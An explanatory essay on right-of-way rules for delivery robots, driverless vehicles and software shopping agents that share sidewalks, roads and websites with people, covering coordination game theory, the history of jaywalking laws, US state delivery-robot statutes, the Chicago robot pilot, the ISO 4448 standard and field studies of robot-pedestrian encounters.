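# Right-of-way rules for AI agents that share sidewalks, roads, websites and markets with people

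## What right-of-way rules do

A right-of-way rule determines who goes first when two users want the same space, moment or resource. The other user yields by stopping, slowing down, waiting or moving aside. Roads, sea lanes, airspace and shop counters have such rules, and most date from a time when every user was a person or had a person at the controls. Delivery robots now share sidewalks with pedestrians, driverless taxis share roads with human drivers, and programs that browse, shop and trade share websites and markets with human customers. These robots, taxis and programs are AI agents, which are systems that sense or read their surroundings and act in them without a person directing each step.

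In 2019 the University of Pittsburgh was testing food delivery robots from Starship Technologies. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, was on Forbes Avenue when she found a robot blocking the only accessible entrance to the sidewalk. By her account, which The Spoon relayed from a local radio station, it left her stuck in the road as traffic approached. The robots apparently waited on the curb ramp for their turn to cross, according to FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot*. The university and Starship took the robots off the street for a review.

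On a website the same kind of encounter is harder to see. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to buy two concert tickets the minute they go on sale. The assistant opens the seller's site, reloads the page several times a second and fills a basket while people are still waiting. The seller objects that it never agreed to serve software. The company behind the assistant answers that the assistant is only doing what a customer asked. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity in much the same dispute over a shopping agent.

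Both encounters pose four questions:

1. Who may enter? The university had to decide whether robots belonged on its sidewalks at all, and the ticket seller has to decide whether to admit programs. A rule on this point is an access rule.
2. Who goes first? Ackerman and the robot both needed the ramp, and the assistant and the human buyers all want the same seats.
3. How much may each use? In September 2026 a runner filmed several robots from the company Coco blocking a single Chicago sidewalk, as ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) reported. Websites have a counterpart in the rate limit, a cap on how many requests one client may make in a given time.
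4. Who answers for a breach? It could be the operator, meaning the company that runs the agent, or the user, meaning the person on whose instruction it acts.

People often confuse access with priority. "Robots don't have rights to be on sidewalks, people do," Burk Chun, a co-founder of the delivery company Serve Robotics, told Fortune (2025). Taken literally, that is a statement about access, and it would keep Serve's own robots off sidewalks. But Burk Chun drew a conclusion about priority, which was that engineers should put people's comfort ahead of the robot's efficiency. A robot that is allowed on a sidewalk should still not stand in the curb ramp.

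### Why an agreed rule beats none

A small game shows why the second question matters. Two users, A and B, reach the same narrow spot at the same moment. Each either goes or yields, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's listed first.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −10, −10 | +1, −1 |
| A yields | −1, +1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose there is no rule and nothing distinguishes the two users, so both follow the same strategy. They cannot both settle on always going, because against someone who always goes it is better to yield and lose 1 than to crash and lose 10. They cannot both settle on always yielding either, because against someone who always yields it is better to go. The only stable possibility is that each goes some of the time. Let *q* be the chance that the other user goes. The average payoff is then −10*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 −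 11*q*, for going and −*q* for yielding. A user has no reason to prefer either option only when these payoffs are equal, at *q* = 0.1.

Each side goes 10% of the time. Both go and crash in 1% of encounters (0.1 × 0.1), both wait in 81%, and one goes while the other waits in the remaining 18%. Each side's average payoff is −0.1.

A rule can assign the roles by something both users can see, such as by letting the user on the right go first. This prevents crashes, and if each user is on the right half the time, the average payoff rises to 0. The rule needs very little enforcement because a user who expects the other to go loses 1 by yielding and 10 by going, while a user who expects the other to yield gains by going. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, in which each player follows a shared signal because doing so is best as long as the other follows it too. *Convention as correlated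 equilibrium* (1995) uses this idea to define convention, adding that each person must want his intended action to be common knowledge.

A gain of 0.1 looks small because a stand-off doesn't reduce either side's payoff in this version of the game. Sugden (2005), in *Coordination*, ranks the outcomes differently for two drivers approaching a crossroads. If both slow down, they still have to settle who goes first, which Sugden considers worse for both than if only one had slowed down. If a stand-off reduces each side's payoff by 2, each side goes 25% of the time, they crash in about one encounter in sixteen, and the average payoff falls to −1.75. A fair rule still brings it back to 0.

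Making drivers more afraid of crashing is a poor substitute for a right-of-way rule. In the lecture notes *Correlated Equilibria*, Roth (2017) gives a crash a payoff of −100 in a similar traffic game and finds that, without a signal, each driver stops with probability 100/101. Crashes become very rare, but both drivers stop in 98% of encounters.

Lewis and Schelling worked out much of the thinking behind such games. In *Convention*, Lewis describes a telephone call that cuts out. Both people want to reconnect, but they can do so only if one calls and the other waits. The rule "the original caller calls back" solves the problem, and so would the opposite rule. Schelling (1980) describes a bystander who jumps into a jammed intersection and starts directing traffic. The directions have only "the power of suggestion", yet drivers obey because even those who wait longest get through sooner than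 they would have in the jam.

That last point depends on how bad things were before the rule. A rule that always sends the same side first also prevents every crash. In the first version of the game, the side that always waits loses 1 per encounter, ten times what it lost with no rule. In the version with costly stand-offs, it loses 1 instead of 1.75, so even a permanently unfair rule leaves it better off. In both versions the waiting side complies once the rule is in place, because going would mean a crash, so its compliance is weak evidence that the rule is fair. Schelling makes the same observation about the white line down the middle of a road, which can be well off-center before drivers on the narrower side gain anything by ignoring it.

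A right-of-way rule has to be clear. In Belgium, drivers must yield to cars coming from the right, but a driver coming from the right loses priority by hesitating before entering the intersection. Fung, in *Right Priority*, blames this exception for many accidents, because the driver on the left has to judge whether the other driver hesitated, and the two may disagree.

### Grounds for priority

The game gives a reason to have some rule, but not to prefer one over another, as long as each assigns the roles clearly and shares out the waiting. Lawmakers therefore have to choose on other grounds, and five are common.

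| Ground | Who goes first | Familiar case | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The user whom a collision would hurt most | A pedestrian before a car | The stronger side must hold back, and has the least to fear if it does not |
| Urgency | The user who loses most by waiting | An ambulance with its siren on | Anyone can claim to be in a hurry |
| Arrival order | The user who came first | A queue at a counter | It favours whoever can arrive early and often |
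| Ability to manoeuvre | The user who finds it harder to stop or turn | A sailing boat before a motorboat | It can reward clumsy design |
| Payment | The user who pays | An express toll lane | It favours the rich |

Both sides can usually see who arrived first, and a rule based on arrival order can work without any authority behind it. Sugden (1989), in *Spontaneous Order*, recalls an unwritten rule in a Yorkshire fishing village, where the first person onto a stretch of shore after a high tide could gather driftwood without interference. Two stones on top of a pile marked it as taken, and the claim lapsed if the pile was still there two high tides later. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020) provides some laboratory support for using arrival order. In its experiment with a game of the same type, players did best when the one in possession stood firm and the other gave way, and coordination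 was highest when the possessor had earned the position.

The grounds for priority can conflict. In Pittsburgh the robot was in the ramp first, so arrival order alone would have left Ackerman in the road. But she was more vulnerable than the robot, traffic was coming, and she had no other way up, so vulnerability, urgency and ability to manoeuvre all favoured her. Most people would readily say that the robot should have moved. A rule for robots has to reach the same answer using only what a robot can detect.

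### How the car took over the street

Priority on city streets has changed before, with the arrival of cars. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007), a history of American cities in the 1910s and 1920s, begins at a time when most people regarded the street as open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others. Under the old common law rule, pedestrians and drivers had equal rights in every part of the roadway. Half the states limited city driving to ten miles per hour or less in 1906, and most judges sided with pedestrians. History News Network quotes Norton on the early years: "it was drivers' job to avoid you, not your job to avoid them."

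People bought cars for their speed, which conflicted with that rule. Norton says in 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch* that by 1923 motor vehicles were killing 17,000 to 18,000 people a year in the United States, three-quarters of them pedestrians. In Cincinnati that year, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. The car trade paid for a large campaign against the proposal, and voters rejected it. Norton argues that the scare convinced the industry it had to change what people thought streets were for.

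One of the auto industry's tools was the word "jaywalker," which meant someone who did not know how to walk in a city. A "jay" was a country bumpkin. Motor clubs and safety campaigns spread the term. Boy Scouts handed cards to people who crossed in the wrong place, and at a safety parade in New York a Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker. The industry's trade association also gave newspapers blank accident forms, collected the completed ones, and sent back statistics with its own conclusions about blame.

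After the publicity, Los Angeles adopted an ordinance, effective January 1925, that confined downtown pedestrians to crosswalks and made them obey traffic signals. At first the police mostly blew whistles at offenders and let the crowd laugh at them, partly to keep cases away from judges who might have upheld pedestrians' older rights. Cities across the country copied the ordinance.

The ordinance still let pedestrians halt oncoming cars at crossings without a signal by raising a hand. Hardly anyone used this right because, as the *Los Angeles Times* put it, "no pedestrian believed" that the cars would stop. As in the go-or-yield game, a right to go first is of little use to someone who expects the other side to go anyway.

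People already make way for delivery robots, though the parallel with cars is limited because the robots are far lighter and slower. *Make Room for Robots* (2026), by Lina Moe and Clinton Andrews in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes a Chicago pedestrian who met one with its headlights on: "we instinctively got out of its way." John Roberts, another Chicago resident, had to dodge a robot while out with his family. He said in a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline that it felt "a little off" on the one strip reserved for walking. Moe and Andrews warn that habits like these can become established before any government has acted. Many US states have statutes on the robots' duty to yield, but these compete with habit, as the Los Angeles ordinance did.

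### What differs with machines

A human driver decides whether to yield at each encounter, often after a glance at the other person. For a robot or driverless car, engineers make most of that decision beforehand, in software. This is a commitment in Schelling's sense, in which a player gives up a later choice so that the other side must adapt. Pedestrians can walk in front of a machine at will once they learn that it always stops, but they will keep out of its way if they learn that it never does.

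Software also makes the decision easy to change. Ali Kashani, the chief executive of Serve Robotics, says in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* that a robot can behave differently when it knows it is near a bus shelter, and that the company began to implement this immediately. Teaching a city's drivers a new habit takes years of publicity and policing, but a software update can reach a whole fleet overnight, along with any mistake in it. People on the sidewalk are not told about the change, so they keep expecting the old behaviour until experience corrects them. Beutler (2018), in *AV, I’m Walking Here! Pedestrians and Self-Driving Cars*, feared that a few programmers would end up setting the behaviour of millions of vehicles, and proposed common standards so that an Audi would treat pedestrians the same way as a Ford. The case for uniformity is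 strong because a convention works only if people can predict what the other side will do, but a bad standard would be wrong everywhere at once.

Software agents are much easier to multiply than robots. Someone has to build, charge and repair every robot, and each one takes up visible space. Serve and Coco together had about 100 in Chicago. A program costs almost nothing to copy, and a thousand copies may look like a thousand customers to a website. Software agents injure nobody, but they can slow a server for everyone else or empty a shop's stock in seconds. A website's owner has one advantage over a city, because it can refuse a request when it arrives if it can tell who sent it.

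The ease of copying programs undermines arrival order more than other right-of-way rules. First come, first served seems fair among people partly because each person can stand in only one place at a time. A buyer with a thousand copies of a program can hold a thousand places in line, so a website operator who wants to keep the rule has to count the people behind the requests.

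## Sidewalk robots and the legal duty to yield

Most US state laws on sidewalk delivery robots, which the statutes call personal delivery devices, contain much the same rule. Florida enacted its version in 2017. The current text, in the Florida Senate's *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2025), gives a robot "all the rights and duties applicable to a pedestrian," but requires it to yield to people on foot and not to "unreasonably interfere" with them or with traffic. The New Hampshire General Court's *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* and the West Virginia Legislature's *Rules for personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* repeat the provision almost word for word. The mobile carriers in these titles are cargo robots that stay within 25 feet of their owner.

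A pedestrian's rights matter mainly against cars. A driver who has to stop for a person on a crosswalk also has to stop for a robot, though drivers may not be looking for one. Z93 Country's *Kentucky lawmakers discuss delivery robots coming to the commonwealth* (2026) reported that Anne Gay Donworth, a Kentucky state representative, described nearly hitting a delivery robot while turning right on a red light. The robot ranks below people on foot, because it has a duty to yield to them. Without that duty, it would have the same status as any pedestrian and could keep a curb ramp by getting there first.

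The duty to yield is absolute, while the ban on interference covers only unreasonable interference. That difference would have mattered to Emily Ackerman, the wheelchair user whom a Starship robot kept off a Pittsburgh sidewalk in 2019, had these laws applied there. An operator could call it reasonable for a robot to wait on a ramp to cross, since pedestrians do the same. That defence would not excuse a failure to yield, but a robot must yield only to pedestrians "on the sidewalk or crosswalk." This would protect a wheelchair user who is still on the crosswalk, but someone whom traffic has pushed outside the markings would have to rely on the ban on unreasonable interference.

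None of the three statutes gives one robot priority over another. When two robots meet at a narrow gap, both have a pedestrian's rights, and their operators have to work out which goes first.

### Signals, plates, brakes and insurance

To use the sidewalk, a robot must obey traffic and pedestrian signals. It must carry a plate with a unique number and the operator's name and contact details, and have brakes that can bring it to a controlled stop. The statutes set no maximum stopping distance. They require someone to monitor or control the robot while it is moving, but don't limit how many robots one person may watch.

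The plate lets an injured person trace the operator of a robot that has driven off, provided someone read the number in time. It would have been useful in Jersey City in October 2025, when an Uber Eats robot built by Avride collided with a cyclist in a bike lane, leaving the cyclist with a concussion and a broken clavicle. The robot appeared to leave the scene immediately, until a bystander stopped it, according to NJDOT BPRC, New Jersey's bicycle and pedestrian resource center. The state had no uniform rules for such robots.

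Insurance pays for the damage once the operator is known. Florida, New Hampshire and West Virginia all require at least $100,000 of liability cover for the "combined operations" of all the robots an operator controls, so a company with a thousand robots needs no more cover than a company with one. A single serious injury could use up most of that minimum, though it may have seemed enough for a handful of machines on a campus.

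The laws are less detailed on enforcement. New Hampshire's statute confirms that state and local police may enforce traffic laws, and Florida's section on the robots contains no penalty of its own. An officer who sees a robot fail to yield has nobody to stop and question, so in practice a complaint has to go through the number on the robot's plate.

### How heavy and how fast

States that require sidewalk robots to yield set very different weight limits for them. Pennsylvania allows robots of up to 550 pounds before cargo, traveling at up to 12 miles per hour on sidewalks, while Washington state allows 120 pounds, according to Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians*. Eric Boerer of the advocacy group Bike Pittsburgh noted that people walk at 3 or 4 miles per hour and that some of the robots could be the size of a refrigerator.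 West Virginia also allows 12 miles per hour.

Smart Cities Dive reported that at the end of 2022, Georgia allowed robots weighing up to 500 pounds to travel at up to 4 miles per hour, while New Hampshire allowed robots weighing up to 80 pounds to travel at up to 10 miles per hour. These different limits allow the same maximum energy in a collision, because a moving object's energy is proportional to its weight and to the square of its speed (500 × 4² and 80 × 10² both equal 8,000).

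| Limits | Weight | Sidewalk speed | Energy at both limits (New Hampshire = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 80 lb | 10 mph | 1 |
| Georgia before 2026 | 500 lb | 4 mph | 1 |
| Georgia at the new speed | 500 lb | 7 mph | 3.1 |
| Pennsylvania | 550 lb | 12 mph | 9.9 |

Georgia's higher speed limit comes from a bill that Clemens (2026), in *States Should Learn from China on Sidewalk Delivery Robots*, described as a nudge from four to seven miles per hour. The governor signed it on May 11, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *Georgia House Bill 986* (2026). If the weight limit stays at 500 pounds, the increase triples the energy of the worst permitted collision. Stopping distance also grows with the square of speed, so a robot traveling at Pennsylvania's limit needs much more room to yield.

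Some robots now in use are far smaller than these limits allow. The Avride model in Jersey City weighs up to 55 pounds and travels at up to 5 miles per hour, so it has about a sixth of the kinetic energy that New Hampshire permits. The cyclist's injuries show that even a light robot can injure people, although the bicycle's speed probably added to the force of the crash.

Louisiana has gone further by treating the robots partly as bicycles. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 606* (2026) gives a robot the rights and duties of "a pedestrian or bicyclist," except for duties that cannot apply to a machine or would "unreasonably burden" its operation. The governor signed the bill into law on May 29, 2026, after the House first passed it 94 to 0 and the Senate 35 to 0, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *HB606* (2026). The law opens bicycle lanes, shoulders and the sides of roads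 to robots where the posted speed limit is 55 miles per hour or less, up from 35. It also drops an explicit requirement for lights at night.

The exception for burdensome duties could be wide, since almost any duty slows a delivery. But it does not appear to cover the duty to yield, which the act states separately as a condition of operating. A Louisiana robot must yield to, or keep out of the way of, all other lawful traffic, including pedestrians. In a bike lane, it must therefore do the same for cyclists, even though it shares their rights against cars.

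### When the state overrules the city

State laws also determine what rules cities may add. West Virginia's law pre-empts, or overrides, any city regulation of the robots that conflicts with it, and it bars cities from limiting the robots' hours or zones of operation. A city there could not, for example, keep robots off a crowded market street on Saturday mornings.

New Hampshire bars cities from banning the robots but lets them impose reasonable restrictions after hearing from those affected. Louisiana's cities could previously prohibit the robots in the interest of public safety, but under the new act they can only regulate them, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2026). By contrast, a March 2026 act in Tennessee lets local governments both regulate and prohibit the robots within the terms of state law, according to BillTrack50's *TN SB1625* (2026).

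In Pennsylvania the bill passed mainly on Republican votes and became law without the governor's signature. Amazon and FedEx had backed similar bills around the country, while pedestrian and disability advocates and the Teamsters union opposed them. Boerer objected that Pennsylvania's law did not let municipalities write their own rules. Karina Ricks, then Pittsburgh's director of mobility, said the city was trying to "assert some level of local control nonetheless."

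Companies want to avoid different rules in every town, and Clemens, who favours faster deployment, also wants to avoid different rules in every state. Federal motor vehicle safety law does not cover the robots because they use pedestrian infrastructure, and he wants Congress to set baseline standards. Uniformity matters for the duty to yield, but much less for hours and zones, which depend on how crowded each street is. A state can set the rule on who yields and let cities decide where and when robots may run. New Hampshire's law comes closest to that division.

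At least 23 states had sidewalk robot laws at the end of 2022, according to Smart Cities Dive, whose count is the last dependable one. The 2026 acts in Georgia and Louisiana amended existing laws, so they don't raise the count. In August 2026, Kentucky legislators were still considering whether to allow the robots. Virginia's state code allows them to operate in Arlington County, according to the county's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington*.

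### The Chicago pilot

Chicago began with a temporary program that then-mayor Lori Lightfoot introduced in 2022, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots*. Coco started deliveries in the West Loop and Fulton Market in December 2024. Serve Robotics followed in September 2025 with a delivery area spanning 14 neighbourhoods.

A resident, Josh Robertson, started a petition to pause the program until the city released its findings on safety and on compliance with the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), held a public hearing and set clear rules. By December 8, 2025, more than 2,350 people had signed and over 350 had submitted incident reports. Moe and Andrews wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that by mid-April 2026 more than 4,300 people had signed and over a quarter of them had filed reports. The number of reports had roughly tripled since December.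 People reported collisions, injuries and robots in the way of wheelchairs and strollers.

These figures cannot be used to calculate an accident rate, because the organizers collected the reports from people who had signed a petition against the robots, and the reports leave out uneventful trips. Bill Conway, the alderman whose ward hosted the tests, told Axios that residents had sent only "a handful of questions," some of them about crowding. The petition itself asked the city to publish the findings that would settle the matter. Two city departments said they were monitoring the robots' effects on safety and sidewalk use.

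The companies defend the robots by comparing them with cars. Serve argues that two-ton cars make about 90% of last-mile deliveries, and that taking them off the road makes streets safer for pedestrians and cyclists. This could well make streets safer to cross, but the robots are a new obstacle on the sidewalk, where a wheelchair user may have no other route.

Several aldermen asked residents of their wards for opinions. In February 2026, one of them announced that he would block further expansion in his area after what Moe and Andrews call overwhelming community feedback. Around the same time, videos showed two robots shattering the glass of bus shelters. Neither crash involved priority between a robot and a person, but both made it harder for the companies to ask for trust.

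A runner filmed a pile-up of Coco delivery robots in Chicago's Lincoln Park, according to CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026). ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that Coco apologized for the inconvenience and blamed a "deployment error," saying several robots had rerouted at the same time while leaving their station for the day.

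A duty written for a single robot works poorly for such a cluster, because each robot might stop for every pedestrian while the group still blocks the sidewalk. The ban on unreasonable interference in statutes like Florida's fits better, but it applies only after the interference has happened. A permit could instead cap the number of robots per block or require an operator to stagger departures, and both conditions would be easy to check.

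Coco and Serve also face two class actions, filed in October 2026, that accuse them of illegally collecting biometric information, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* (2026). The pilot ends after May 2027 unless the city council votes to extend it.

### Bans, pauses and permits elsewhere

Toronto, Knoxville in Tennessee and Jackson in Wyoming have banned delivery robots from sidewalks and bike lanes before writing any rule on who must yield. A ban is simple to enforce, because a police officer only has to see a robot there, but it also rules out any help the robots might give people who cannot easily leave home.

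In March 2026, the city council of Glendale, in Los Angeles County, voted 3 to 2 for a moratorium on food delivery robots while it prepares regulations, as Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots* reported. Serve had been operating there since January 2025, and local law neither allowed nor prohibited it. Some council members did not know how many robots there were or who ran them. One member had recently seen a robot with a missing wheel blocking an accessible ramp. The mayor, Ara Najarian, called the moratorium "a knee-jerk reaction" and noted that restaurants liked the robots.

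Any duty to yield has a gap when a robot breaks down, because a machine that has lost a wheel cannot move aside, however good its software is. A rule for that case has to bind the operator, for instance by setting a deadline for removing the robot.

Serve responded to the moratorium by moving its Glendale robots to nearby parts of Los Angeles. That city sets speed limits and weight caps and requires accessible signage and data sharing, much as it does for rental scooters and street vendors. Moe and Andrews recommend such permits because a city can attach conditions without waiting for new state or federal powers. A city can also use permits to collect the basic facts that Glendale's council lacked.

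In Britain the robots spread before Parliament had legislated for them. In October 2026 the campaign group Living Streets called for robots to be banned outright from pavements, the British term for sidewalks. It counted seven towns and cities with robots already running and three more about to start, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026). The group cited a YouGov poll in which 60% of people said the robots should not be on pavements and four in five thought they could cause problems for blind people and people with limited mobility. It gave neither the sample size nor the dates, so the poll is hard to assess.

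Living Streets said that no laws governed the robots and that the government had not approved the trials. Simon Lightwood, answering for the Department for Transport in July, said that the robots operated in partnership with local authorities. These statements are compatible, because a council can cooperate with an operator even if no law governs the robots. Lightwood also said that a bill before Parliament would allow new trials, with the aim of "a clear, lawful route to market," which suggests that the current route is neither clear nor lawful. Local leaders would decide whether to host a trial, and the government promised to consult the public before making any permanent rules.

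Meanwhile, the delivery company Deliveroo was preparing to use Coco's robots in London's Canary Wharf. Its chief executive, Miki Kuusi, predicted that people's fears would fade once they saw the robots on the street. Fears of many other machines have faded this way, but most of the incident reports in Chicago's petition came after residents had lived with the robots for months.

### Robots with a claim to go first

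Bern Grush, who leads the drafting of an international standard for robots in public places, thinks a rule that robots must always yield is too simple. In the World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces*, he gives the example of an automated wheelchair in an airport whose passenger cannot steer it. Making that passenger wait for everyone on foot would penalize them for a disability. A robotic guide dog has to keep its blind user safe, which may sometimes mean holding its course. A robot taking emergency supplies to a cardiac patient may not have time to stop for every group of shoppers.

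The wheelchair and the guide robot are easier to accommodate than Grush implies. Each accompanies a visible person, and lawmakers can give both the person and the machine the priority that the person would have alone. Louisiana's definition of a personal delivery device already covers only machines made to carry cargo and goods, so it excludes a wheelchair with a passenger. A general rule that robots always yield would need an express exception for wheelchairs and guide robots.

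Medical cargo is a harder case because people on the sidewalk can't see what a robot is carrying. Grush rejects ambulance-style sirens for sidewalk robots because the noise would be unbearable. He suggests distinctive colours or symbols, gentle chirps like those at pedestrian crossings, and phone alerts for people with impaired sight or hearing.

He acknowledges that a logistics company could program its robots to exaggerate their priority, and that a traffic authority would struggle to check whether a robot was really carrying medical supplies. A clear path speeds up a lunch delivery as much as a defibrillator delivery, and the operator can display the symbol for free.

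Suppose, for illustration, that stepping aside does a pedestrian 1 unit of harm and that delaying a real emergency does the patient 20. A considerate pedestrian should then step aside as long as at least one signal in 20 is genuine. If a district has ten medical robots, the signal is worth obeying as long as no more than 190 other robots copy it. If more do, people do better to ignore it, and the medical robots lose their priority along with the robots that copied them.

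Ambulances avoid this problem because governments control who may use a siren and punish misuse. Grush wants something similar for robots. In Traffic Technology Today's *How R2D2 is inspiring sidewalk robot safety*, he describes identifying marks and electronic signals that would let sensors detect a robot with no scheduled business on the sidewalk. His main worry there is hijacked machines. The marks and signals would show whose robot it is, but an inspector would still have to open the box or audit the operator's delivery records to find out whether the trip was urgent. Until robots have a system like the one for sirens, it seems safer to require them to yield by default, with narrow exceptions for those that visibly carry or guide a person. This rule will occasionally delay a medical delivery, but a courier on foot or a bicycle can take the most urgent ones.

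### The unfinished international standard

Grush leads ISO 4448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. Its first part, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), is a technical report that introduces the subject and defines terms. The report states that a robot, like a bicycle, has no "social rights," but that it may have the right-of-way in some circumstances. It attributes any agency a robot appears to have to the fleet operators and the people who control robots remotely, which makes it difficult for an operator to blame the machine.

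The report's most practical idea is the "shy distance," the minimum gap that a robot must try to keep from bystanders. A public authority sets the base figure, and rules for particular situations use multiples of it. In the report's example, a robot may pass another robot at half the shy distance but may have to stay three shy distances behind a person it is following. If a city chose one metre, those gaps would be half a metre and three metres. Engineers can program a distance and an inspector can measure it, unlike "unreasonably interfere," though the distance has to fit the width of the sidewalk.

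The rest of the series is well behind schedule. Grush's organization, the Urban Robotics Foundation, had aimed to complete it in 2025 and had promised 16 parts in stages from 2024 in an earlier newsletter, *ISO-4448*. Part 1 came out in August 2024. Work on a draft of Part 2, on operational concepts, began only in October 2025, according to the *Intelligent transport systems* entry from the German standards body DIN. A working group has drafted Part 3, on how a robot anticipates risks at middle distance, but ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* entry still lists it as under development.

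By late 2024, the parts that matter most for right-of-way had made the least visible progress. Genorma's *ISO/PWI TS 4448-5* covers robots' access to human pathways, and Genorma's *ISO/PWI TS 4448-7* covers their behaviour once there. Both were still proposals, received that May. ISO standards have no direct legal force in the United States, although Moe and Andrews suggest that cities could write parts of this one into their permits as it matures. For now, a city can borrow the definition of shy distance but has to choose its own distance.

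## What happens when people and robots meet on a sidewalk

The state statutes require robots to yield, but we can't tell from complaints like those in Chicago how often robots do. To find out, researchers have filmed robots at work or walked alongside them. They have found that robots often stop for people, and people step around robots even more often.

### Close encounters on an Arizona campus

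The most detailed measurements come from Northern Arizona University, where Starship has run delivery robots since March 2019. For *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (2022), Gehrke, Russo and colleagues filmed ten busy spots for five days in autumn 2021 and reviewed 187 hours of video from mealtimes and class changes. Crashes are too rare to study in a week, so the researchers measured post-encroachment time, the time between one party leaving a spot and the other entering it. They classed times of up to 1.5 seconds as dangerous, though they call their thresholds "somewhat subjective and arbitrary."

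The researchers analysed 201 encounters, of which 169 involved pedestrians, 23 cyclists and nine other people such as e-scooter riders. The mean time was 2.79 seconds. Of the 192 encounters with pedestrians or cyclists, 40 (21%) were dangerous. The mean and the 21% cover only close encounters, because the researchers discarded any with a time above five seconds. Their traffic counts imply that robots passed the cameras roughly 3,000 times, so about one pass in 15 led to a close encounter and one in 75 to a dangerous one.

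In 12 of the pedestrian encounters, the time was zero. *Got robot delivery?*, a Northern Arizona University press release, counts all 12 as collisions. There were at most 12, because according to the original report, a time of zero could also mean that the person's body was directly above the robot, which was less than two feet tall.

Pedestrians swerved in 105 of their 169 encounters, took no action in 56 and stopped in only three. The report does not list the robots' moves separately, but people and robots together made about 70 complete stops, so robots must have made nearly all of them, stopping in about a third of encounters. When robots gave way, they mostly stopped, while people went around.

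The robot also went first in 28 of the 38 dangerous encounters with pedestrians, crossing less than 1.5 seconds ahead of the person, which is hard to describe as yielding. In half of those 28 cases the pedestrian did nothing, perhaps because they had not noticed the robot or could see that it would clear their path. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a more severe encounter were nearly six times as high when the robot arrived first. The odds halved when the two were traveling in opposite directions, probably because the person could see the robot coming.

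Encounters between pedestrians and robots seem to depend more on crossing paths than on crowds. One spot where three paths joined the main one had 55 of the pedestrian encounters, although it was almost 21 feet wide. The two spots with the most pedestrians had 11 in total. Gehrke and colleagues recommend robot routes that run parallel to the flow of pedestrians and cross it as rarely as possible.

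### Who makes room on city streets

City sidewalks have a wider mix of people than campuses do, as well as dogs, café tables and workers unloading goods. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023) covers a 2021 pilot in Pittsburgh with robots made by the startup Kiwibot. Each robot weighs 34 pounds and is about 45 centimetres wide. In 25 hours, observers described one person stepping into the road to avoid a robot. She was walking two small dogs that had started barking at it, and a cyclist had to swerve around her.

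The observers saw no collisions or near collisions, and credited light foot traffic and the way the robots stopped and waited. But the city's log of the six-month pilot records a collision with a seated café customer. No more than three robots ran at once, so Pittsburgh offers little evidence about a busy fleet. The same program ran in Detroit, San José and Miami-Dade County, where participants also reported no significant conflicts with pedestrians. Nico Larco, a co-author of the program's report, told Streetsblog SF's *'Pedestrian Delivery Robots' Have a Lot of the Same Challenges As … Pedestrians* that this may be because each city had fewer than ten robots and some routes had very few people.

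Stopping also caused some trouble. When one Pittsburgh robot stopped for a mother and four children, the family gathered around it for about a minute and blocked the sidewalk. Two boys stood in front of another robot until a Kiwibot employee came over.

*Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2023) analysed about 12 hours of video of Starship robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton, England, where people made room for the robots in ways a passer-by might not notice. Two people walking side by side moved into single file and squeezed past a lamppost. A restaurant worker pulled a trolley out of a robot's way, and a window cleaner stopped work to let one through. A robot that stops to protect someone in front of it can also endanger people behind it. One braked so abruptly, for no reason visible on the street, that the pedestrian behind nearly tripped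 over it.

*Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) describes the most one-sided encounters, based on a week of walking alongside commercial robots at each of two sites in Seoul. People consistently had to give way. The robots rarely moved to avoid anyone and instead sounded a car horn or played a polite female voice asking people to let them pass. At the more crowded site, many people were looking ahead or talking on the phone and dodged the knee-high robots only at the last moment.

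A robot that honks until people move would be hard to reconcile with the American duty to yield. However, Cheon and Shin give no counts, and they describe their findings as partial because their paper is mainly about a research method. The English study doesn't give a rate either. Both studies are consistent with the Arizona figures, in which pedestrians changed course in most close encounters.

### Managing the robots or giving them a lane

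A city that wants fewer of these encounters can regulate the robots or separate them from people. Tan and Guan, in *Under What Conditions Does Dedicated Space for Sidewalk Delivery Robots Outperform Shared*, compare the two approaches in a simulation of a straight, 50-metre stretch of sidewalk. They vary its width from 1.8 to 4.2 metres, the number of pedestrians over five levels, and the number of robots from zero to 30 an hour. That makes 175 conditions, and in each they test three arrangements:

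- Free sharing, with no special rules.
- Managed sharing, with a speed cap of 1.0 metre per second, a limit of 15 robots an hour, and a duty to stop and wait whenever a pedestrian is within 1.5 metres to the side.
- A painted robot lane 0.8 metres wide.

Ten random draws for each combination give 5,250 runs. The model first estimates the expected number of encounters from the two flows and the width. It then draws a post-encroachment time for each encounter from a distribution fitted to the Arizona data, adding between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds if robots must yield. Among the arrangements that delay people with reduced mobility by at most two seconds more than managed sharing does, the best is the one with the fewest encounters whose post-encroachment time is three seconds or less.

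Managed sharing was best in 46% of conditions and the painted lane in 33%, according to the paper's summary. The paper's breakdown by sidewalk width gives slightly lower averages of 43% and 31%. The lane was best in 23% of conditions at 1.8 metres and 43% at 4.2 metres, because wider sidewalks have more room for it.

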